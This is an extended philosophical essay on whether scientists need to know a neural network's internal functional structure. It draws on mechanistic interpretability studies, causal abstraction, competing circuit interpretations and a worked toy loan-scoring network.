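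Suppose training had given the loan network a third hidden unit, max(0, x − 30), and the output unit subtracted five times its value. The third unit gives 0 for anyone who earns up to 300,000 euros, so everything the clerk has told ordinary applicants would still be correct. But someone with an income of 400,000 euros and no debt would get a score of 40 − 5·10 = −10, and the bank would refuse the loan. The clerk could explain thousands of decisions without discovering this. An engineer would know it before anyone so rich applied, but only if they had examined all three units, which is why Kästner and Crook ask for the *whole* functional structure.

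Kästner and Crook's real example is CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. In 2021, Goh and colleagues reported that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook say that nobody could have foreseen this through ordinary reliability testing. An XAI method that highlighted the label would show that it mattered, but not why it outweighed the apple. Goh and colleagues also found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. If the rest of the network receives much the same signal from the word "phone" as from a phone, we would expect this mistake.

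The case shows that researchers can use knowledge of functional structure to explain a failure, but it is weaker evidence that they need such knowledge to predict one. Kästner and Crook do not say whether the researchers predicted the effect from the neurons or explained it after noticing it. Someone who knew only that CLIP had learned from captioned images on the internet, many of which contain writing, might also have thought of trying a label.

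Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport used a system with a similar weakness to scan for weapons. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system "properly understand" its capacities and limitations. These reasons concern public safety more than science, so the argument, if it works, applies to explanations for the public as well as those for scientific journals.

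### How researchers look for the parts

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the search for the internal mechanisms that produce a trained network's behaviour. Kästner and Crook think it should use strategies from the life sciences. Researchers break a behaviour into simpler tasks (decomposition), find which part of the system performs each task (localisation), and test their account by intervening on the parts or rebuilding the system from them (recomposition).

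Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. For each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, the researchers generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They then grouped the neurons by what they seemed to respond to, such as lines, colour contrasts or curves. Starting from neurons that seemed to detect curves, they traced the connections back towards the input to see what each earlier group contributed. They found that the network first detects simple edges, then combines these into lines and slight curves, and then combines those into curves.

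The researchers tested whether the curve neurons responded to curves in general or only to a few familiar curved objects. They showed InceptionV1 artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the neurons still responded. One researcher then set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. The new network responded to the same images in much the same way as InceptionV1. This is strong evidence for their account, because a wrong one would probably have produced a network that behaved differently.

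The curve detectors involve more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe in a few sentences what the detectors do. However, this description covers only one part of one network. Kästner and Crook call it a proof of principle, and it is still far from an explanation of the whole network.

### Explanations for theorists

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* takes its distinction between explanations for non-specialists and for theorists from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers uses "explainability" for explanation aimed at ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis. He uses "interpretability", in a narrow sense, for explanation aimed at theorists, who may want to know how a language model learns from data or encodes a model of the world.

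But the distinction alone does not give theorists a reason to look inside a model. Chalmers divides interpretability into mechanistic and *behavioural* kinds, and the behavioural kind analyses only a system's inputs and outputs. A researcher who never looks inside a model may therefore still be explaining it to theorists.

Some of the theorists' questions do seem to be about a system's inner workings. Chalmers wants to know what a system treats as true and what goals it has. He points out that believing a certain group is often refused loans is very different from having that as a goal. A bank would want to know which was true of its system, and a record of past refusals might fit both. But philosophers disagree about whether answering such questions requires looking inside. Chalmers recalls that Donald Davidson tried to work out people's beliefs and desires from their behaviour alone, while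 David Lewis allowed himself all the physical facts about the person.

A stricter account of what mechanistic researchers are after comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation:

- It is *model-level*, which means that it explains the neural network itself and not the larger software system around it.
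- It is *ontic*, which means that it cites things that really exist in the model and not just convenient fictions.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*, which means that it follows the process step by step from input to output without gaps.
- It is *falsifiable*, which means that evidence could show it to be wrong.

Other researchers use the word "mechanistic" more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four uses, from a narrow one that requires a causal claim to a broad cultural one that covers all interpretability research.

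Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a model. It is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too. For example, someone might say that the loan network computes

score = x − 3y + 4 + max(0, y − x) − 2·max(0, 2 − y)

This formula gives the correct score for every possible applicant. For the refused applicant, with x = 4 and y = 3, it gives 4 − 9 + 4 + 0 − 0 = −1. But both of its max terms are 0 here, while both hidden units in the bank's network output 1, so the formula is faithful to the network's behaviour but not to how the network computes the score.

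A researcher who believed the wrong formula would still predict every score correctly, so explanatory faithfulness is not always necessary for prediction. Kästner and Crook mention prediction and control together, but faithfulness seems to matter more for control. If the bank wants the penalty for debt to start at 30,000 euros instead of 20,000, an engineer who knows the functional structure can change the −2 in the second hidden unit to −3, which raises the refused applicant's score from −1 to 1. Changing the −2 in the output unit to −3 would instead increase the penalty and lower the score to −2.

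### Finding errors

One of Creel's two further reasons for scientists to want transparency is that mechanistic explanations require it. This reason won't persuade anyone who rejects the mechanists' account of explanation.

Her other reason is that transparency helps scientists find *artefacts*, which are results or behaviour that a fault in the computer system causes and its designers did not expect or want. Scientists can often check a large computation only with another computation. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, algorithms discard all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors register each second, so a fault in the sorting could remove the data that would have revealed it. When physicists considered using neural networks for this sorting, some objected because they wanted to be able to check why the system kept some collisions and discarded others.

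However, Creel's case of the two cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, does not fit this reason very well, because comparing their *results* revealed the coding errors. The comparison showed that something was wrong but not what, so researchers then had to look inside the packages and check details such as the accuracy of the numerical integration to make the results agree.

The same two stages would apply to a neural network, but the second would be harder. If two networks disagree about an image, the fault may lie in what one of them has learned rather than in its code. Researchers could not find such a fault by reading the code, so they would need to know something about the network's functional structure. Comparison also fails when two systems have the same fault, since they will then agree on the wrong answer. Creel's argument therefore gives researchers a good reason to want access, at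 least when they have to repair a model and not just decide whether to use it.

### Predictions from the inside

If Kästner and Crook are right, researchers who know how a model's parts work should be able to predict behaviour they have not yet observed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report a small but clear example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on computer code. During training they forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

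They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, the model did much worse on the task.

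In one task, the model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It needed two if the list was inside another list. The researchers worked out a circuit of seven nodes and four connections. One part responds to every opening bracket. Another part averages this response over all the tokens (small pieces of text) so far. If the average is high enough, a third part makes the model close two brackets.

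This way of counting depends on the length of the text. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two of them in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly. Both the complete model and the isolated circuit failed in this way. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, although the researchers had derived the prediction from a sparse model.

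This prediction came from studying the model's workings, and it was correct. But Gao and colleagues do not report that earlier testing had missed the problem, and someone who tried longer lists could have found it. It is hard to find a clear case from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers used an account of a circuit to predict a failure that thorough testing had missed. Such a case would be much better evidence that researchers need this kind of access.

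There is broader evidence that knowledge of mechanisms helps when conditions change. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct. In one of their five tasks, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two limits. They first studied how the model does this under familiar conditions and found where it stores the values its answer depends on. They then changed something that should make no difference, such as replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign, and the model made more mistakes.

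Huang and colleagues' best method inserts stored values from the model's run on a new question into its runs on other questions. If the model then gives the same answer it gave to the new question, that answer probably depended on those values and not on irrelevant details, so the method rates it as likely to be correct. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Under familiar conditions, their methods did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. Under changed conditions, they did clearly better than existing methods, and the best one improved the average score by 13.84 percent.

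Some of the existing methods also used information from inside the model, but regardless of whether it affected the answer. So the advantage seems to come from knowing what the parts do, not just from having access to them. For the more open-ended tasks, the researchers had identified only part of the mechanism, and it still helped. These results support Kästner and Crook's view that functional knowledge improves prediction, but not their view that it has to cover the whole functional structure.

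### Could testing be enough?

A critic might reply that researchers could predict a model's behaviour by testing it more. If a model makes no mistakes in 10,000 randomly chosen cases, researchers can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.03 percent of cases of that kind. This is enough for many purposes and requires no knowledge of the model's parts.

But the guarantee applies only to cases like the ones in the test. Photographs of apples with the word "phone" on them are rare, so CLIP could have passed a very large random test and still had the weakness. Researchers can't test every possible case either, because even a model with just 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2^300 possible combinations of them, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Kästner and Crook conclude that testing has to be combined with knowledge of how the model works.

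Testers can, however, look for unusual cases instead of choosing at random, and they can use what they know about the training data to guess where a model might fail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends this kind of testing to mechanistic researchers. It argues that careful studies of unusual cases and patterns of failure can show which mechanism a model is likely to have, so opposing "behavioural" to "mechanistic" research is misleading. Gao and colleagues themselves had to run their model on long lists to check their prediction.

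Knowing the parts therefore helps researchers decide what to test, but for any particular failure, someone might have thought of the right test without looking inside the model. The argument for looking inside is stronger when researchers want to rule out failures that nobody has thought of. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a related use of mechanistic analysis, which is to test whether a model's success depends on robust structure or on shortcuts that work only in some conditions. A model that uses a shortcut can pass every test in which the shortcut works. But to be sure that a model has no such weakness, researchers would have to examine all the parts that could matter, and it is doubtful that they can do this for large models.

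### Large models

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott wrote a 2025 article called *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* reports that they accuse the field of being "reductionist", and replies that a mechanistic explanation can describe large-scale parts as well as small ones, without treating the small ones as more real. This seems right, and it fits with Olah and colleagues' explanation of curve detection, which does not describe 50,000 parameters one by one. But the reply only defends mechanistic explanation in principle. It does not show whether researchers can produce such explanations for very large models.

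Kästner and Crook consider this difficulty for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. They agree that nobody could examine the parameters one at a time, but point out that the same patterns often recur in many places, that computers can do some of the analysis, and that what researchers learn about one language model may apply to others. The long lists that fooled both sparse and ordinary models give some support to the last point. They add that the work may be worth the effort where mistakes are dangerous, and that slow explanation could even be an advantage, because it would give politicians and the public time to react before anyone used a system widely. That may be a good argument for explaining a system before using it widely, but it does not make the research more likely to succeed.

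The results so far give reason for caution. Gao and colleagues say that keeping a model interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters is an unsolved problem. GPT-3 has thousands of times as many parameters. They say their sparse models are very inefficient to train and will probably never match the most capable models. They have begun to use sparse models to interpret existing ordinary ones, but call these results preliminary. Even in the small models, they worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

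Kästner and Crook also reply that researchers can benefit from a mechanistic explanation that stops short of the parameters, and that a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough. This is plausible, but it weakens their original argument, which said that predicting behaviour in new situations required knowing how the whole system works. If a partial or abstract account is often good enough, then researchers need to know only some of the functional structure, and how much depends on what they want to predict. An engineer who relies on a partial account may still leave out the part that matters, as the loan network's third unit shows.

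Size may not be the only obstacle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic interpretability also depends on explanatory optimism, their term for the assumption that humans can understand most of what matters to a model's behaviour. A model might rely on "alien concepts" that nobody can translate into human terms. They leave arguing for the assumption to later work. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful, because researchers can invent new concepts when the old ones fail, as they have often done in biology. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that people usually interact with software systems that combine a model with other tools, or with several models at once. A complete account of one network might not be enough to predict what such a system will do.

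### General laws of training

Physicists can explain the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Scientists might likewise explain a great deal about neural networks without describing what any part of a particular network does. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a science of this kind, which they call *learning mechanics*, is beginning to emerge. It would describe mathematically how networks change during training and would mostly predict averages and other large-scale quantities.

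One of their examples is the learning rate, which determines how much the training procedure changes the parameters at each step. With the standard set-up, the best value becomes smaller as networks become wider (have more units per layer), so engineers have to find it again for each new size, which takes a lot of computation. Theorists worked out how the initial parameters and the learning rate should depend on the width, and with their method the best setting stays nearly the same. Engineers can now find it on a small network and use it for a large one. The theorists made this successful prediction about networks in general without referring to curve detectors, bracket counters or any other learned part.

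This surely counts as science, so not every scientific explanation in machine learning needs a model's functional structure. But a theory of this kind explains something different from what Kästner and Crook want to explain. A law might predict how often CLIP will misclassify images without predicting that it will mistake a labelled apple for a phone. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to help each other. Learning mechanics is also far from complete. Researchers know that the errors of large models fall in a regular way as the models and their training data grow, but no theory can yet reliably predict how fast.

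General laws may also help researchers judge when the search for parts can succeed. Simon and colleagues list several assumptions that mechanistic researchers make, often without stating them. Two of these are that what a network has learned is located in particular parts of it, and that complex calculations are built from simpler ones that can be studied separately. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will show when these assumptions hold. Where they fail, a researcher may have complete access to a network's parameters and still not find parts with distinct functions.

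## Is there a single functional structure to be found?

A researcher who searches a network for parts with distinct functions may find none, or may find that several conflicting accounts of the parts all pass the tests. Anyone who says that a scientific explanation must describe *the* functional structure of a model assumes that the model has just one. If it has several, it is unclear what deeper access is supposed to reveal.

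### Two banks, one set of decisions

Suppose a rival bank has trained a second network, which computes

score = x − 3y + 4 + max(0, y − x) − 2·max(0, 2 − y)

This formula, given earlier as a wrong account of the first bank's network, correctly describes the rival's. In the rival's network, the two inputs also feed straight into the output unit, which adds x − 3y + 4. One hidden unit gives the amount by which debt exceeds income. The other, the debt unit, gives the amount by which debt falls short of 20,000 euros.

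For any number a, max(0, a) = a + max(0, −a). If a is 3, both sides are 3, and if a is −3, both sides are 0. Applied to the two hidden units of the first bank's network, this gives

max(0, x − y) = (x − y) + max(0, y − x)

max(0, y − 2) = (y − 2) + max(0, 2 − y)

Subtracting twice the lower line from the upper one gives the rival's formula. The two banks therefore give every applicant the same score, and no one could tell their networks apart by rerunning applications.

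An engineer could tell the two networks apart by silencing the debt unit, which means forcing it to output 0. For the refused applicant (x = 4, y = 3), this raises the first bank's score from −1 to 1. The rival's score stays at −1, because the applicant owes more than 20,000 euros and the rival's debt unit already outputs 0. For someone with an income of 20,000 euros and a debt of 10,000, both networks give a score of 1. Silencing the debt unit leaves the first bank's score unchanged but raises the rival's to 3, enough for a loan.

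The difference also matters to anyone who wants to change the networks. To start the debt penalty at 30,000 euros instead of 20,000, the first bank's engineer changes one number, but the rival's engineer has to change two, the 2 in the debt unit to a 3 and the constant 4 to a 6.

So behaviour does not determine functional structure, which is a reason to examine a network's internal workings. But the example does not show that either network has more than one functional structure. That would require a single network to fit several accounts of its structure equally well, and whether it does depends on what counts as fitting.

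### Testing an algorithm against a network

The most exact answer available is *causal abstraction*, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in 2019 and Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if intervening on the algorithm's steps has the same effect as intervening on the matching states inside the network.

To test this, researchers first write down an algorithm with intermediate steps. For the loan decision, it might calculate the surplus of income over debt (S), then the debt beyond 20,000 euros (E), and then S − 2E. Next they choose a mapping, which pairs S and E with internal states of the network. In the first bank's network, these states are the two hidden units.

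Researchers then run the network on two applicants, copy the state that stands for E from one run into the other, and check whether the score changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, they might pair the refused applicant, whose E is 1, with someone who has an income of 60,000 euros, a debt of 10,000 and an E of 0. With E changed to 0, the algorithm gives the refused applicant a score of 1 − 0 = 1. In the first bank's network, copying the debt unit's value from the other person's run also gives 1. In the rival's network, the debt unit's value is 1 for the person with the smaller debt, and copying it lowers the refused applicant's score to −3, so the algorithm fails the test. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps where the network's score matches the algorithm's prediction.

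However, networks often spread a piece of information over many units, so researchers let a mapping combine several units to represent one step. In the rival's network, suppose S stands for x − y + max(0, y − x) and E for y − 2 + max(0, 2 − y), where x and y are the signals that go straight to the output. These sums are exactly the surplus and the excess debt, and the rival's score equals S − 2E. Swapping E now works. Setting E to 0 for the refused applicant, with S and both hidden units unchanged, means changing the direct signals from 4 and 3 to 3 and 2. The score becomes 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, as the algorithm predicts.

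So the rival's network does not implement the first bank's algorithm if each step must be a single unit, but implements it perfectly if a step can be a sum.

### Forty-five thousand interpretations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit one small network. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so a computer could check every possible circuit.

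They used both common strategies for finding a mechanism. One is to find a circuit and then work out what it does. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR without error. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that each unit's activity could represent. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

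The other strategy is to choose an algorithm first, then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 ways to build XOR from simpler gates and tested two of them on this network. They found 159 different mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for both algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

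These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two accounts as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only about where in the network it is. Running a circuit by itself shows what it can do but not whether the whole network relies on it. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so researchers have little evidence to rule out a wrong account. It makes sense that networks trained to do more had fewer interpretations.

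Even so, researchers apply the same kinds of test to much larger models, where they cannot check every alternative. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked. A circuit for the whole network could end in any of these, so the network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209. They grant that the problem might disappear in large language models, but say someone would then have to show why.

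### When the mapping does the work

Allowing sums let the first bank's algorithm into the rival's network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
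- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network does in fact solve the task.

They argue that these assumptions are reasonable for many real models, though some can fail.

A result like this could hold because a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from a layer's state, if the layer keeps all the information about the input. The mapping can then calculate what the algorithm would do and choose a state that makes the network produce that answer. The mapping itself would be doing the calculation researchers wanted to find in the network.

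Sutter and colleagues showed that this can also happen in practice. They used sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Their candidate algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the right one. They tested it on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible mapping, the accuracy reached 100 percent even in untrained models with random parameters, which could not do the task.

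Linear mappings, which allow only weighted sums, gave more sensible results. In the largest model, they came close to perfect accuracy only after full training. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they sometimes don't. Researchers may therefore miss a real algorithm if they insist on linear mappings, but allowing more complex mappings risks finding an algorithm the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks and recommend deciding case by case.

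Another of their experiments suggests a partial remedy. When they fitted the flexible mapping to sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. A genuine account of how a model handles names should also work for new names. Requiring this would exclude many spurious mappings, but not the one for the rival bank, which uses only sums and works for every applicant.

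### Clocks and pizzas

A dispute about *modular addition* shows how hard it can be to count algorithms even in a well-studied case. In modular addition, numbers return to zero on reaching a fixed value, much as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found a network that places numbers on a circle and adds their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition with 59 as the fixed value and reported a second algorithm. It averages the positions of the two numbers to get a point inside the circle, then works out which "pizza slice" contains that point.

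A network that uses the Pizza algorithm should give a weaker signal for the right answer when two numbers are far apart on the circle, because their average is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a simplified transformer but not in a standard one. They also isolated single circles in the simplified network and compared its outputs with a formula for each algorithm. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. They concluded that small changes in design can lead networks to learn different algorithms from the same data.

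Two later papers by largely the same team disagree, for different reasons. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, for example, a number below 91 can be identified from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The networks use a less exact method, in which each unit responds to a group of possible answers that includes the right one, and several differently spaced groups together single it out.

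Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, deny that there was a difference to explain. They downloaded two of the models that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type, and examined groups of units just after the step where the two algorithms should diverge. In both models, the activity of these units formed a flat disc, the shape expected from Pizza. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. However, Zhong and colleagues did measure a difference in the models' outputs.

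The abstract algorithm is compatible with a more detailed description, just as "both programs sort the list" is compatible with an account of how each one sorts it. But the finding about the disc contradicts the earlier account. If the finding holds up, better measurement has corrected a mistake about what these networks do, which would be hard to make sense of if all accounts of a network's structure were equally good.

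### Same structure, but at what level?

Researchers may be able to tell whether two models work the same way without first knowing how either one works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they create variants of each model by altering parts that do not contribute to the behaviour. They check whether a model's internal states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If they don't, the two models probably share an interpretation.

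Sun and Toneva first tested the method where they knew the right answer. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method also gave plausible results for real language models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Similarity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families, in line with earlier studies of their circuits.

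This is good evidence that differences in structure are real enough to measure. But the measurement depends on the level of detail chosen. If an interpretation treats the whole calculation as a single step, the two banks' networks are equivalent, because they give the same scores. If it lists every weight, only an exact copy is equivalent. Sun and Toneva argue that a definition that avoids this choice leads to absurd results. Using their method also requires knowing which parts don't contribute to the behaviour, so someone must first have found a suitable circuit.

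Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose treating the choice of level of explanation as a hypothesis. Researchers would start with neurons, circuits or larger patterns of activity, then check what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes. Some earlier studies found that a model's algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components that carried it out changed. When this happens, the algorithm is probably a better level than the components.

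Hu and colleagues also warn that researchers can find a part that matters without learning what it does. If researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions, which makes the silenced one look more essential than it is. In a neural network, removing a part can make it look less essential than it is, because later parts may partly compensate for the loss.

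Silencing the first bank's debt unit raises the refused applicant's score by 2. This result fits the correct account, that the unit measures debt beyond 20,000 euros, but it also fits a rival account, that the unit gives 1 to anybody who owes more than that. Testing an applicant with a debt of 40,000 euros would distinguish the two, because silencing the unit would then raise the score by 4 on the correct account and by 2 on the rival. At least some rival accounts remain possible only because nobody has done the experiment that would rule them out.

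### More criteria, or more than one decomposition

One response to the remaining rivals is to add criteria until only one account is left. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an account should cover all of a network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. Sutter and colleagues' experiment with new names gives some reason to also require that the account hold for inputs that weren't used to find it. Simplicity alone is not enough, since it did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a quite different account.

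Stricter criteria would remove many bad accounts, but a criterion needs a justification beyond leaving fewer accounts. For example, a rule that each step must correspond to one unit would settle whether the rival bank uses the first bank's algorithm, yet researchers abandoned that rule for good reasons.

This response preserves the full meaning of the claim that science needs a model's functional structure, but it makes that requirement very hard to meet. A researcher with all the parameters and unlimited time for experiments might still not know which account of the structure to give. Méloux and colleagues allow that this may never change. Physicists likewise have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying quantities and make the same predictions.

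*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends the other response, which is to give up the search for one true decomposition. Its main example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. When researchers change the tool's settings, one feature may split into several narrower ones. Many see this as a sign that researchers have not yet found the right features. But biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and different aims may call for different decompositions.

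This works well for split features and for the abstract algorithm behind Clock and Pizza, since a coarse description and a fine one can both be true, but less well for the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues kept the aim and the kind of description fixed, and the accounts still conflicted. If a unit is described as computing AND in one account and OR in another, a difference in purpose does not make both descriptions true.

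A pluralist could reply that either account is acceptable if both predict the model's behaviour equally well. Defenders of one method for finding mappings have argued similarly. When critics pointed out that swapping states can activate normally dormant pathways, so the explanation misrepresents the mechanism, the defenders answered, among other things, that it still helps to predict and control the model. That may be enough for an engineer, but not for a scientist who wants to know how the model normally works.

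The evidence is therefore stronger for several decompositions at different levels than for conflicting ones at the same level. This makes the claim about science more modest, because researchers need a functional structure that is accurate at the level their question requires but don't have to show that it is the only one. Kästner and Crook can still demand the whole functional structure at that level, since an account at any level can leave out a part that matters.

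## Does a scientist who uses a model to study the world need to see inside it?

Scientists outside machine learning mostly use a model as an instrument for studying something else, such as diseases or particles. Biologists have learned a great deal with microscopes without being able to explain the optics, so it isn't obvious that these scientists need to know a network's functional structure at any level. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because often nobody can explain the network the way a specialist can explain a microscope's optics.

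### Coins on a checkerboard

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to scientists understanding the world with such models is *link uncertainty*, not opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon they study.

She starts with a model that involves no machine learning. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know why so many cities are racially segregated. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square whenever more than 70 percent of its neighbours were of the other kind. He repeated this until no coin had to move. The coins ended up segregated, even though under his rule a coin could stay where it was in the minority.

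This is a *how-possibly explanation*. It shows that segregation could result from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. A *how-actually explanation* would identify what caused segregation in a particular city. Schelling couldn't give one, because nobody had shown that people move house because of such preferences. Limited evidence that they do appeared about twenty years later. If researchers had instead found that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would not have explained segregation in any real city, however well they understood how it worked.

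Schelling's explanation is the same whether he implements his model with coins or with a computer program in any language. Similarly, a climate scientist can rely on a program that calculates factorials without knowing which of two standard methods it uses, since both give 7! = 5,040. Sullivan calls such gaps in knowledge *implementation black boxes*. She thinks a trained network contains more of them, and deeper ones, but that they need not stop anyone from understanding the phenomenon.

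Sullivan accepts that scientists need some knowledge of the model. If all we knew about Schelling's model was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, we could hardly use it to explain anything. For a neural network, she thinks it is enough to know how its makers trained and tested it and to have a rough idea of which features it relies on. Scientists can get this idea from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. A map might show that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. In a later paper, she again contrasts these higher-level features with a model's inner details, which she thinks matter much less. By this standard, someone who used the loan network to study borrowers would need to know that it relies on income and debt, but not that it has two hidden units.

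### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan tests her view by comparing three networks that are about equally opaque.

The first, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Its makers trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients and tested its predictions of 78 conditions on 76,214 of them. It improved predictive accuracy by 15 percent and did surprisingly well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Joel Dudley, one of its makers, said "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan thinks it shows how one could predict many diseases from records alone and suggests correlations worth studying. But it does not explain why a patient falls ill. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test so many people for diabetes at routine check-ups that having had the test does little to distinguish one patient from another.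 This suggests that for other diseases the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and those decisions do not cause disease.

The second network recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link is much stronger. Sullivan holds that this network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least for patients with white skin, since the training images showed few other patients.

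The third predicts people's sexual orientation from their faces. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified the gay man with 91 percent accuracy. For women, the figure was 83 percent. Its makers took this as support for a theory that traces sexual orientation to hormones before birth. But the photographs came from dating websites, and the makers noted that the network used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. Hormones before birth do not determine how someone poses for a dating profile. The link here is so weak that Sullivan thinks we can learn nothing from the network about the origins of sexual orientation.

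Since the three networks are equally opaque and differ so much in what scientists can learn from them, Sullivan concludes that the link makes the difference. But because opacity is the same in all three cases, the comparison shows only that the link matters, not that opacity doesn't. Similarly, if three plants get the same water and different amounts of light, differences in their height can show that light affects growth, but not whether plants need water.

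### Räz and Beisbart's reply

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart made this point in a reply to Sullivan, objecting mainly that she is right only if "understanding" means something fairly weak. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, take up Räz and Beisbart's distinction between *objectual* understanding, of a subject matter as a whole, and *explanatory* understanding, of why something happens. Someone can gain objectual understanding by learning which things go together, without an explanation. Räz and Beisbart accept that scientists can get this from an opaque network. They think explanatory understanding requires something close to a how-actually explanation, and that scientists need to understand networks better than they do now to get it.

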